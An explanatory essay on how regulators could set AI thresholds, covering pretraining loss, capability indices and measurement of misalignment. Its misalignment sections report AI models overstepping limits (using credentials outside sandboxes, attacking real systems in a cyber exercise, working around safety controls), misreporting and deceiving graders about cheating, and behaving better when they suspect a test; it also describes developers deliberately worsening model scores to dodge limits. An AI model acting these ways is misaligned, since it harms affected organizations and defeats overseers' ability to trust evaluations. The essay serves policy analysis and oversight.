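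Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* uses open-weight models, which anyone can download and test, to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit on pretraining loss. Among reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, Epoch's index rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, which Ivanov isn't sure of, capping loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Developers who could no longer improve pretraining would also presumably work harder on everything else.

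### A separate scale for each company

Loss depends on what text a model predicts and how the developer divides the text into tokens. Suppose one company's method splits a passage into 100 tokens and its model averages a loss of 0.90, for a total of 90. Another company's method splits the passage into 120 tokens and its model averages 0.80, for a total of 96. The second model has the lower loss per token but predicts the passage worse. In *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, O’Shei (2026) rejects the measure partly because of this dependence, and adds that loss can't be used to predict how an agent will behave once it has access to real systems.

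Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix the arithmetic in the example. The choice of text is a bigger obstacle as long as OpenAI tests its models on private code and Anthropic uses its own data. Kaplan would therefore compare only the slopes of the two companies' loss curves, but slopes also depend on the text. If a developer adds more code to its training data, its loss will fall faster on code than on novels, even if the model has improved little at anything else.

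Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and some readers worried that its chart doesn't correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the chart's shape was a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubted it, though OpenAI had acknowledged that its set of test text was small.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for all the companies. That would remove most of the difficulty in comparing them, but companies would still have an incentive to train models in ways that distort the result.

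### Making a model look worse

Developers want the best score they can get on an ordinary benchmark, but a loss limit would give them a reason to make their best model look worse than it is. They could easily do this by making its predictions worse. Larsen and colleagues imagine a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite as soon as one appears in the test text.

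An auditor would notice that, but a milder version could still change the score substantially. If a model with a loss of 0.76 were made to assign a probability of one in a million to one correct token in every hundred, each of those tokens would contribute 13.8 to the total instead of about 0.76. This would raise the average loss by 0.13 to 0.89, close to that of o3. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data, and to retrain models briefly to bring out hidden abilities. They also admit that it may be unclear what counts as cheating. For example, a company might have a legitimate reason to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which could also change its loss.

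A limit based on an index has the same weakness, since a developer could train a model to fail the tests.

Their other main worry is that if researchers kept finding better algorithms that they weren't allowed to use in large training runs, someone could steal the ideas, or a company could apply them all at once when the limit rose. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on pretraining algorithms too. They also point out that Pachocki named nobody to decide whether a company had crossed a limit. They still support the proposal as a first standard that companies could improve, because they think AI development should slow down now, regardless of exactly where the limit is set.

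### What an index leaves open

Kaplan's examples show that loss misses something, but an index is also flawed because it depends on which benchmarks it includes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for a recent speedup in four measures and found none in the fourth, an index built from a programming test called WeirdML V2. That test allows five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggested that the lack of a speedup may be because recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. An index built mainly from tasks that developers train for will rise faster than one built from tasks they don't focus on.

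Benchmarks also stop measuring progress as models approach the maximum score. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Understanding AI reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. An index can remain useful if its makers keep adding harder tests, but its estimates for the newest models may rest on few of those tests. Epoch's 90% interval for o1 is about 3 points wide, while its interval for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is more than 6 points wide, equivalent to over five months of progress.

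If a regulator had set a limit of 162 on Epoch's index that summer, only Fable 5 would have exceeded it, with a score of 162.5. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, Claude Opus 5 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol 161.1, but the intervals around all four scores include 162.

The formula also sets the size of a point on the index, and a rise from 130 to 140 isn't necessarily as large an improvement as a rise from 150 to 160. This matters for measuring acceleration. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and said this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, but OpenAI didn't release the first reasoning model until September. In another analysis, Epoch starts the faster trend with that release and finds 14 points of progress a year since then, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024.

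OpenAI's loss figures show the break in February 2026, nearly two years after the first of these dates. Both measures could be right, because reinforcement learning could have raised the index in 2024 without affecting loss, and pretraining could have improved later. But a rule that applies when progress doubles would have taken effect at very different times depending on the measure.

### What Kaplan proposes, and who would benefit

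Kaplan proposes tracking overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, and sharing the data with OpenAI and other companies. The ability to evade monitoring is closer to what Pachocki wants to control than either loss or a general index. The speedup in AI research is harder to measure, as METR's disputed estimates of Anthropic's acceleration showed. A combination of measures is also harder to turn into a limit than a single one, because somebody has to decide what happens when the measures disagree.

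Both men published figures that help their competitors. Pachocki acknowledged this but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. Before Kaplan's reply, Mowshowitz had complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests but hadn't named a concrete alternative to loss.

OpenAI's chart includes an unreleased model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra. A first limit just below that model's loss would not constrain the company at first, but one just above it would make OpenAI set aside a model it has already trained. In either case, OpenAI could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning, which it used to train o1 and o3.

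Anthropic could do the same, but if it does need unusually little compute, a loss limit would remove its advantage under compute thresholds. An index would restrict both companies' gains from reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. It would also give whoever chose the benchmarks considerable influence, and outsiders can't recalculate Anthropic's version because most of its tests are private.

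## Measuring misalignment

Pretraining loss and capability indices track what a model can do. Two models with the same index score can still differ greatly in alignment, that is, in whether they behave as people intend. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned release of a model because of its results in alignment tests. A regulator might want to turn such decisions into a rule by setting a maximum rate of misbehavior, but people use "misalignment" to mean at least three different things.

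### Disobedience, deception and harmful aims

A model can break its instructions, for instance by using a password without permission. It can deceive people, for instance by claiming to have finished a task that it hasn't. Or it can have aims that would cause harm if it acted on them, even if it has behaved perfectly so far. A model can have one of these problems without the others. One that refuses an order to falsify safety records is disobedient but not dangerous. A model with harmful aims might follow every instruction until it had something to gain by stopping.

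Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, uses a definition close to the third meaning. Under this definition, a computation inside a model is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave). Such a computation "need not be observable", and Anthropic concedes that the tools for understanding it may not exist yet.

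The definition also leaves out honest mistakes. Mowshowitz relays an objection from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares that a model could carelessly start other AI agents and produce misaligned ones without being misaligned itself. A regulator concerned with damage would probably want to count that case.

| Meaning | Natural measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disobeying instructions | Rate of violations in staged tests, or incidents in real use | The model may recognize a test, and people find only the incidents they look for |
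| Deceiving people | Open-ended audits, in which an investigator tries many situations and a judge scores the transcripts | A good lie can fool the judge |
| Having harmful aims | Evidence from the model's internals | Nobody can yet read a model's aims reliably |

### A 3.1% violation rate and a model that suspects a test

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate the model. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Claude Mythos 5.

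A few dozen scenarios would be enough to show that the fall from 39% was not due to chance. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% would need roughly 60,000 independent scenarios per model to be statistically significant, so it is no basis for ranking the two newer models.

Another result makes even the large improvement harder to interpret. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its test results will overstate how well it behaves in real use.

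Some arithmetic shows how much better. The observed rate is an average over two kinds of scenario:

Observed rate = (share recognized × rate when recognized) + (share unrecognized × rate when unrecognized)

If the model also suspected a test in 96% of the sandbox scenarios and never broke out in those, all the violations would come from the other 4%, where the rate would be 3.1 ÷ 4, or 78%. If suspicion made no difference, the rate would be 3.1% in both kinds of scenario. The observed overall rate of 3.1% is compatible with both possibilities.

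The upper figure is an extreme case, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a narrower measure from Anthropic. An investigator with tools for examining the model's internals reviewed each transcript from an audit of Mythos 5.2, and a judge scored whether awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. If the same share applied to the sandbox scenarios, and again the model never broke out in the scenarios where it was aware in this sense, the rate in the rest would be at most 5.4%. So the range of possible rates depends heavily on which kind of awareness is counted. As cheema complains, Anthropic published little about whether awareness made the model behave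 better or worse, or by how much.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an outside experiment that looked for an effect. It used an environment built to tempt models into cheating, and added one line at the start of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The drop may not be typical, because peralice picked this one environment for the change that seemed most telling, and described it as very obviously artificial. But the experiment is easy to repeat, and it measures the quantity missing from the equation above.

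Average awareness can also hide where the problem is worst. For the earlier Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, this was much more common in scenarios about resisting shutdown or acting with great autonomy. A regulator would most want to trust the results from those scenarios.

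In its August risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that awareness may be more common than it believes, but argues that awareness only partly undermines its assessment. Mowshowitz thinks it could do much more damage if a model really is dangerous. An invented example supports this. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has dangerous aims, and that a safe model passes a test 97% of the time while a dangerous one passes 10% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 0.5%. Now suppose that a dangerous model would recognize the test 96% of the time and behave well whenever it did. It would pass about as often as a safe one, so the chance would stay at about 5%.

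### Incidents outside the tests

Real incidents avoid some of this difficulty because nobody staged them. But a count of incidents depends on how hard people look for them, and a rate also depends on what they divide the count by.

In August 2026, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of a cybersecurity exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. That is 21% of runs, though with so few runs the 95% interval is wide, from about 11% to 35%. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off.

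In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 of its transcripts of cyber tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three cases of unauthorized access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no other case as serious.

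Three in 141,000 is one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The second rate is lower mainly because Anthropic added a huge number of transcripts in which Claude probably had no opportunity to break into anything. AISI's figure of one in five comes from a different exercise that used a broader definition of an incident. How often Claude attacks real systems depends on the situations it is in, so none of the three figures is a general rate.

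In all four of Anthropic's cases, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. A model that thinks nothing is real may take less care, so a model that suspects a test could behave worse in some tests than it would in real use. Without an experiment like peralice's for each kind of scenario, an outsider can't tell whether to adjust the score up or down.

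Ordinary use produces smaller incidents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of the company's own use caught the model working around safety controls or giving other agents more freedom than it should have. Such cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model). As far as Anthropic could tell, the model was trying to complete the user's task, not pursuing an aim of its own. But a long task can take a thousand completions. If the cases were spread at random and the rate were exactly 0.01%, almost 10% of such tasks would include at least one. A limit of 0.01% would therefore be much stricter if it applied to tasks than if it applied to completions.

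These real incidents seem to have influenced Anthropic's judgment more than the test scores did. Mythos 5.1 behaved better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's audit, but the same system card rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low" because the incidents had made the company less certain.

### Audits, internals and training for the test

An audit covers many kinds of behavior, so it can find problems that nobody thought to test for, but its results can conflict. Mythos 5.1 went along with misuse and unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5, but it was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have completed a task. Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 a slight regression from Opus 5 overall. A company that gave more weight to false claims might have ranked Mythos 5.1 higher.

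Deception is especially hard to count because a reviewer who believes the model's explanation will record a deceptive run as honest. When peralice first looked at the runs that a grader had marked as cheating by Fable 5.2, the model's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed wrong. Peralice then looked more closely and found that the numbers in the model's descriptions of its solutions differed slightly from those in its code.

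Evidence from a model's internals can help distinguish a violation from a mistake. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that analysis of its internals indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. The model also didn't always say when it was aware of being tested, so anyone who read only its reasoning would have undercounted how often it was. However, researchers or other AI models have to interpret this kind of evidence. It is a reason to investigate further, but it would be hard to turn into a rate that two laboratories could reproduce.

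With several measures, researchers can also detect training that improves one score and little else. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training older Claude models. A model trained on cases like those in a test of misbehavior did better on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a quite different task, reduced its own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Documents about Claude's constitution and stories of AIs behaving well also helped.

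A low misalignment score is stronger evidence of alignment if the developer's training didn't resemble the test. The score can mislead even if the developer is honest, because a developer that sees a model fail will naturally train it on similar cases, much as legislators adjusted their maps until the scores passed. An auditor who wanted to use the score would need access to the training data as well as the results, or a second test that the developer had never seen.

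### METR's reasons for agreeing that the risk was low

In October 2026, METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

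Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only that report would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring.

If METR is right, the "low" rating was mostly a judgment about capability, and the case for it weakens as models become more capable, even if their behavior doesn't change. In a summary of its tests of Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic still rated the risk from Mythos 5.2 as low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed, but described Anthropic's marginal risk ratings generally as "a function of vibes", meaning that the company gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgment. He thought this usually led to good decisions. A company can defend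 such a judgment internally, but a court or a competitor would want to know what result would have changed it.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had decided against it. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

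The decision shows that alignment tests can stop a commercial release even when no law requires it. Those statements describe two kinds of failure, which correspond to the first two meanings of misalignment, but give no score or cutoff. "More" deception implies a comparison, presumably with OpenAI's earlier models. If so, alignment could get slightly worse with each new model and might never be counted as a failure.

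OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Outsiders could not tell from the company's statements about GPT-6.1 whether GPT-6.2 Astra had met the standard that GPT-6.1 missed or whether the standard had changed.

### What a limit on a rate would need

A legal limit such as "no more than 1% misaligned behavior" would be meaningless until someone specified the situations in which to measure it. Suppose a model takes an unauthorized shortcut in 3.1% of test scenarios that offer one, and one real task in a thousand offers one. If the model behaves the same way in real use as in the test, it will take a shortcut in about one in 32,000 real tasks. A developer could meet a 1% limit by adding easy scenarios to the test, so the rule would have to specify the mix. It could require a sample of real tasks, which rarely contain the dangerous situations, or a set of difficult scenarios, which would not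 show how often the model misbehaves in real use.

The rule would also need weights for severity, and no experiment can establish the right ones. Suppose that in 1,000 runs model A commits 30 minor violations, such as reading a file it should have left alone, and model B commits five minor ones and one serious one, such as deleting a company's backups. By a simple count, B is better, with a fifth as many violations. If a serious violation counts as much as 25 minor ones, the models are equal, and if it counts for more, A is better.

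What a test can show about the failure rate also depends on the number of trials. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate when none of the trials fail.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
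| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

The last row matters for systems that people use on a huge scale. A model that handles 100 million tasks a day with a failure rate of one in a million would still fail 100 times a day. Ruling out a higher rate would take three million trials without a failure.

When a model fails some trials, the outcome can depend on who has the burden of proof. With a 1% limit and 300 trials, a developer can show that its model is below the limit only if there are no failures, while a regulator can show that the model is above it only if there are at least seven. With one to six failures, neither can prove its case, so the side with the burden of proof loses.

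The trials must also be independent, and in tests of AI models they often aren't. A developer might run ten scenarios 100 times each and report 1,000 trials. If runs of the same scenario tend to have similar results, with a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 trials provide about as much information as 20 independent ones, and seeing no failures rules out only failure rates above roughly 15%. Adding scenarios would help much more than repeating the same ones.

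Even three million independent trials would bound the failure rate only in situations like the ones tested. If the model detected that every trial was a test, the bound of one in a million would apply to its behavior under observation, and its behavior elsewhere could be much worse.

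## How a regulator could choose a threshold and give reasons for it

A regulator who waited for a measure without such flaws would never set a threshold. EPA's evidence on ozone was also imperfect, but the agency explained its number well enough to satisfy the courts. How strong the explanation must be depends on the consequences for those who cross the threshold.

### Four jobs for a number

| Job | Consequence | What the regulator has to show | Example |
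|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Crossing it starts a closer examination | Few dangerous models stay below it | The compute filter that Heim and Koessler recommend |
| Presumption | Crossing it shifts the burden of proof | The presumed answer is usually right, and the other side can get the evidence to rebut it | The EU's 10²⁵ operations |
| Safe harbor | Staying within it ends the inquiry | Almost nothing within it is dangerous, even after developers start aiming for it | Utah's S.B. 1011 |
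| Absolute limit | Crossing it is unlawful, whatever the explanation | Almost nothing beyond it is acceptable | Missouri's 15% efficiency gap |

A threshold chosen for one purpose can end up being used for another. Supporters defended the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations as a trigger, but it also serves as a safe harbor, which needs much stronger evidence. North Carolina's judges likewise took a figure meant to identify suspect maps and used it to protect maps.

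### The value judgment in a cutoff

Suppose safe models score 60 on average on some test of dangerous ability and dangerous ones score 80. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and 5% of models are dangerous. A regulator blocks every model that scores above a cutoff. Its possible errors are misses, which let dangerous models through, and false alarms, which block safe ones.

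At the best cutoff, blocking a model and allowing it have the same expected cost:

Share dangerous × likelihood of the score if dangerous × cost of a miss = share safe × likelihood of the score if safe × cost of a false alarm

For these two curves, a dangerous model is e^((x − 70) ÷ 5) times as likely as a safe one to score x. The ratio is 1 at a score of 70, halfway between the averages, and about 20 at a score of 85. But safe models are 19 times as common. If a miss costs R times as much as a false alarm, solving for x gives:

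Cutoff = 70 + 5 × ln(19 ÷ R)

If both errors cost the same, R is 1, ln 19 is 2.94, and the cutoff is 84.7. If a miss costs 100 times as much, ln 0.19 is −1.66 and the cutoff is 61.7. Out of 1,000 models, 50 of them dangerous, the results would be:

| Cutoff | Dangerous models allowed | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 84.7 (errors cost the same) | 34 of 50 | 6 of 950 |
| 61.7 (a miss costs 100 times as much) | 2 of 50 | 411 of 950 |

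Two regulators could agree on every fact here and still choose cutoffs 23 points apart. A regulator who picks 80 because it is a round number is treating a miss as about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm, even if unintentionally. A more accurate test would narrow the gap between the two regulators' cutoffs. With a standard deviation of 5 instead of 10, they would be about 74 and 68.

The 5% is a guess, and a wrong guess moves the cutoff too.

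| Share of models that are dangerous | Cutoff if errors cost the same | Cutoff if a miss costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93 | 70 |
| 5% | 85 | 62 |
| 20% | 77 | 54 |

A cutoff of 70 is right if 1% of models are dangerous and a miss is about 100 times as bad as a false alarm, or if 20% are dangerous and a miss is only four times as bad. Nobody can tell from the cutoff alone which assumptions were behind it, so a regulator should publish both the share of models it assumes are dangerous and how much worse it assumes a miss is than a false alarm. Otherwise a company that wants a looser limit can present a disagreement about how much risk the public should bear as a technical dispute about the share.

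The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the threshold is used. If it only triggers an evaluation, a false alarm means an unnecessary evaluation, but under a ban, it means losing everything the model would have been useful for. The same regulator could therefore reasonably evaluate models that score above 62 and ban those above 85. About 460 of the 1,000 models would score above 62, and only 48 of those would be dangerous. That many false alarms would be tolerable for a trigger but absurd for a ban. A safe harbor for models below 85, however, would protect two-thirds of the dangerous ones.

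The example assumes that somebody has already sorted the models into safe and dangerous ones, which is the hardest part. People disagree about what makes a model dangerous, and Warrington had the same difficulty when labeling invented elections as fair or unfair. A regulator would have to say which harms count before it could estimate either curve.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long debated whether to write numbers into law. Louis Kaplow, in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), compares a ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour with a ban on driving at an excessive speed. The first is a rule, because lawmakers decide in advance what is too fast, and the second is a standard, because a judge decides afterward. Rules take more work to write, since somebody has to work out the answer beforehand, while standards take more work to apply, and also to obey, since people have to predict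 what the judge will think. Kaplow concludes that rules are worth the effort for conduct that is common and much the same each time, and that standards are better for conduct that is rare and varied.

By this reasoning, AI regulation needs both numerical thresholds and standards applied case by case. Many developers need to know whether a law covers them, and most can't afford a legal opinion, so a numerical threshold suits that question. But few models each year come close to being too dangerous to release, and they differ in what they can do and who can use them. An agency can examine each of those on its merits. It can also apply a standard before release, which matters because a judgment after an irreversible disaster would come too late.

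John Braithwaite argues in *Rules and Principles* (2002) that precise rules give less certainty than standards when the conduct is complex and changing and a lot of money is at stake, because well-advised companies find their way around each rule. AI development fits that description, and the gerrymandering cases give his argument some support. But standards can also leave people uncertain. North Carolina's legislators had met the published numbers for their Senate map and still couldn't tell whether the judges would accept it.

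One proposal for AI relied on a standard of this kind. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and give the federal government power to block unsafe models. A duty of care generally requires reasonable precautions and lets a court or agency decide what was reasonable. It can cover a danger that nobody foresaw, but a developer may not learn what it required until after something has gone wrong.

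### When measures disagree

A regulator with several measures also needs a way to combine them. Suppose two tests both behave like the one in the example, have independent errors, and each have a cutoff of 70.

| The regulator flags a model if | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The only test is above 70 | 16% | 16% |
| Either test is above 70 | 2.5% | 29% |
| Both tests are above 70 | 29% | 2.5% |
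| The average is above 70 | 8% | 8% |

A rule that treats a model as dangerous if it fails any one test misses the fewest dangerous models. It is also the hardest rule for a developer to game, because the developer has to pass every test, though Ratliff and colleagues' Pennsylvania maps showed that this is still possible. The main drawback is false alarms, which become more common as the regulator adds tests. With ten independent tests of this quality, 82% of safe models would fail at least one. Anyone who wanted to block models generally, or a competitor's in particular, would therefore lobby for more tests.

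Requiring all the measures to agree, as Utah's S.B. 1011 did in defining undue favoritism, has the opposite fault, because a developer needs to fix only the score that is easiest to change.

Averaging does best in the table, but only because both tests measure the same danger. If one test covered biological weapons and the other cyberattacks, a model that scored 95 and 40 would average 67.5 and pass, although it might be very dangerous. Developers would also focus on whichever score was easiest to lower. Choosing weights for the average would mean deciding how much one harm matters compared with another.

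A regulator can instead weigh the measures case by case and explain the result, as Gibson did in Utah. Only this method can take into account that a test has obviously gone wrong. But its errors are harder to predict, and companies can game the arguments instead of the scores, which gives those with more experts an advantage. North Carolina's judges also misreported some of the scores they were weighing, and a formula would at least have forced them to get those right.

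A regulator should decide how to combine measures based on what they are for. Measures of different harms should have separate thresholds, and crossing any one should be enough. Several imperfect tests of the same harm are better averaged, provided their errors are independent. If the same trick defeats both tests, the second adds nothing. For a trigger short of a ban, a regulator could accept either high training compute or a high score on a capability index. This rule would have caught the efficient Claude models that a limit of 10²⁶ operations misses. A ban needs more agreement between measures, or a written judgment.

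### What experts agree on

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. About a quarter of the experts came from academia, and most of the rest came from government, companies and civil society.

| Statement about thresholds | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify them | 1.56 |
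| Conflicts of interest can influence how people set them | 1.54 |
| They should be justified | 1.42 |
| Panels of different stakeholders should set them | 1.08 |
| They should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Crossing a risk threshold should strictly decide the matter | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set them | −1.43 |

The experts agreed much more about procedure than about substance. They wanted thresholds to have a justification, but none of the four ways of justifying a risk threshold scored above 0.63. Expert opinion, comparison with other industries and cost-benefit analysis scored almost the same, and the risks that people accept in daily life scored about zero. They firmly opposed using training compute alone to decide that a risk was unacceptable. People from companies leaned slightly against using training compute to identify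 systems for further scrutiny, while everyone else leaned in favor.

The survey is from autumn 2024, before several of the relevant disputes. Schuett and colleagues didn't ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that leaving this out may have suggested that thresholds were. So the survey is better evidence of how experts would want a threshold set than of whether they want one.

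### Who should choose, and how to keep the number honest

A panel can advise, but when its members disagree, somebody has to decide, as EPA did on ozone. For AI, elected legislators should make the value judgment, at least in outline, about how much a miss matters compared with a false alarm. An agency should then turn that judgment into a test score, which it can change when the tests change. Companies know the most about their models and should supply the evidence, but they also gain the most from a loose limit. In September 2026, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and allies as different as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies urged the Senate to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding standards.

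A regulator should expect developers to train for the test. In the invented example, if training on similar questions lowered the dangerous models' average score from 80 to 70 without making them any safer, the share of them missed at a cutoff of 62 would rise from 3% to 20%. A regulator can reduce this problem by telling developers what the test covers but keeping the questions secret. But outside critics can't check a secret test. Publishing each set of questions after its last use would let them look for flaws then. Secrecy also doesn't stop a model from behaving better when it detects that it is being tested.

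A verifier needs access to more than scores, including the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's study. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a stronger arrangement in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsor has since revised. The biggest developers would have to retain a licensed verification organization that could see unredacted records at any time. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. A developer that chooses its own verifier can choose a lenient one, which the bill addressed partly through licensing and partly through yearly reports to Congress on the verifiers' independence.

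A regulator also needs to set a date for reviewing the threshold. EPA's five-year cycle would be far too slow for AI, where a test can go from hard to useless in a year. But a review is a chance to weaken the limit, as Anthropic did when it narrowed its definition of doubled progress. A regulator could prevent that by applying each revision only to models whose assessment has not begun. The July FRONTIER Act would have let the new regulator raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it, even though better algorithms let more capable models fall below a fixed threshold every year.

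Finally, the regulator should publish the thresholds it rejected and explain why, as EPA did for ozone. Nobody can yet estimate the harm from AI models as well as EPA could for ozone, but an agency could at least list the existing models that each candidate threshold would cover. In the summer of 2026, lowering a limit on Epoch's index from 162 to 161 would have covered at least three more models, from two companies. Anyone who proposed 162 should have to explain why those models could be left out, and whether a one-point difference is meaningful when the scores are uncertain by several points.

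### The case against numbers

The OECD and AISI brought together AI companies, regulators and people from the nuclear and aviation industries at the 2025 AI Action Summit. They discussed whether AI could have precise risk limits like the aviation limit that Koessler and colleagues cite. Participants pointed out that AI systems are new and keep changing, that there are few past incidents to learn from, and that a general-purpose system can do harm in too many ways to list. Some replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. They accepted that any threshold contains value judgments, and that expressing it as a probability can hide how much it depends on them.

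Critics who take these points seriously often prefer a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and medical devices already require safety cases. A developer writing one has to address its own model's dangers and safeguards, including any that no standard test covers, and has no score to aim for. Expert judgment has a similar appeal. METR drew on many kinds of evidence that no formula could have combined when it judged that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk.

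But the developer usually writes the safety case, and a persuasive document can be wrong. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that its safety case was full of errors, and that those involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A safety case also has to show that a system is safe enough, so someone still has to decide how much risk to accept, and is less likely to state that decision.

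Numbers make it easier to see when a standard is applied inconsistently, which is a reason to use them even when they are too crude to decide the matter. With a published score and cutoff, outsiders could have told whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had missed. A regulator can use the cutoff to determine when a developer must stop and produce a safety case, then have reviewers judge whether the case is good enough. If the reviewers approve a model that scored worse than one they rejected, they should have to explain why in writing.

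### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress in December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet government safety standards. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Like the MONITOR Act, it would rely on independent organizations for testing.

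These differences could matter more than any number in the bills. An approval system normally puts the burden of proof on the developer. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the government would have had to justify an emergency order, which would lapse after 45 or 90 days unless the Secretary made new findings. If a model's test results were too close to the limit for either side to prove its case, the model would probably stay off the market under an approval system but remain on it under the Act.

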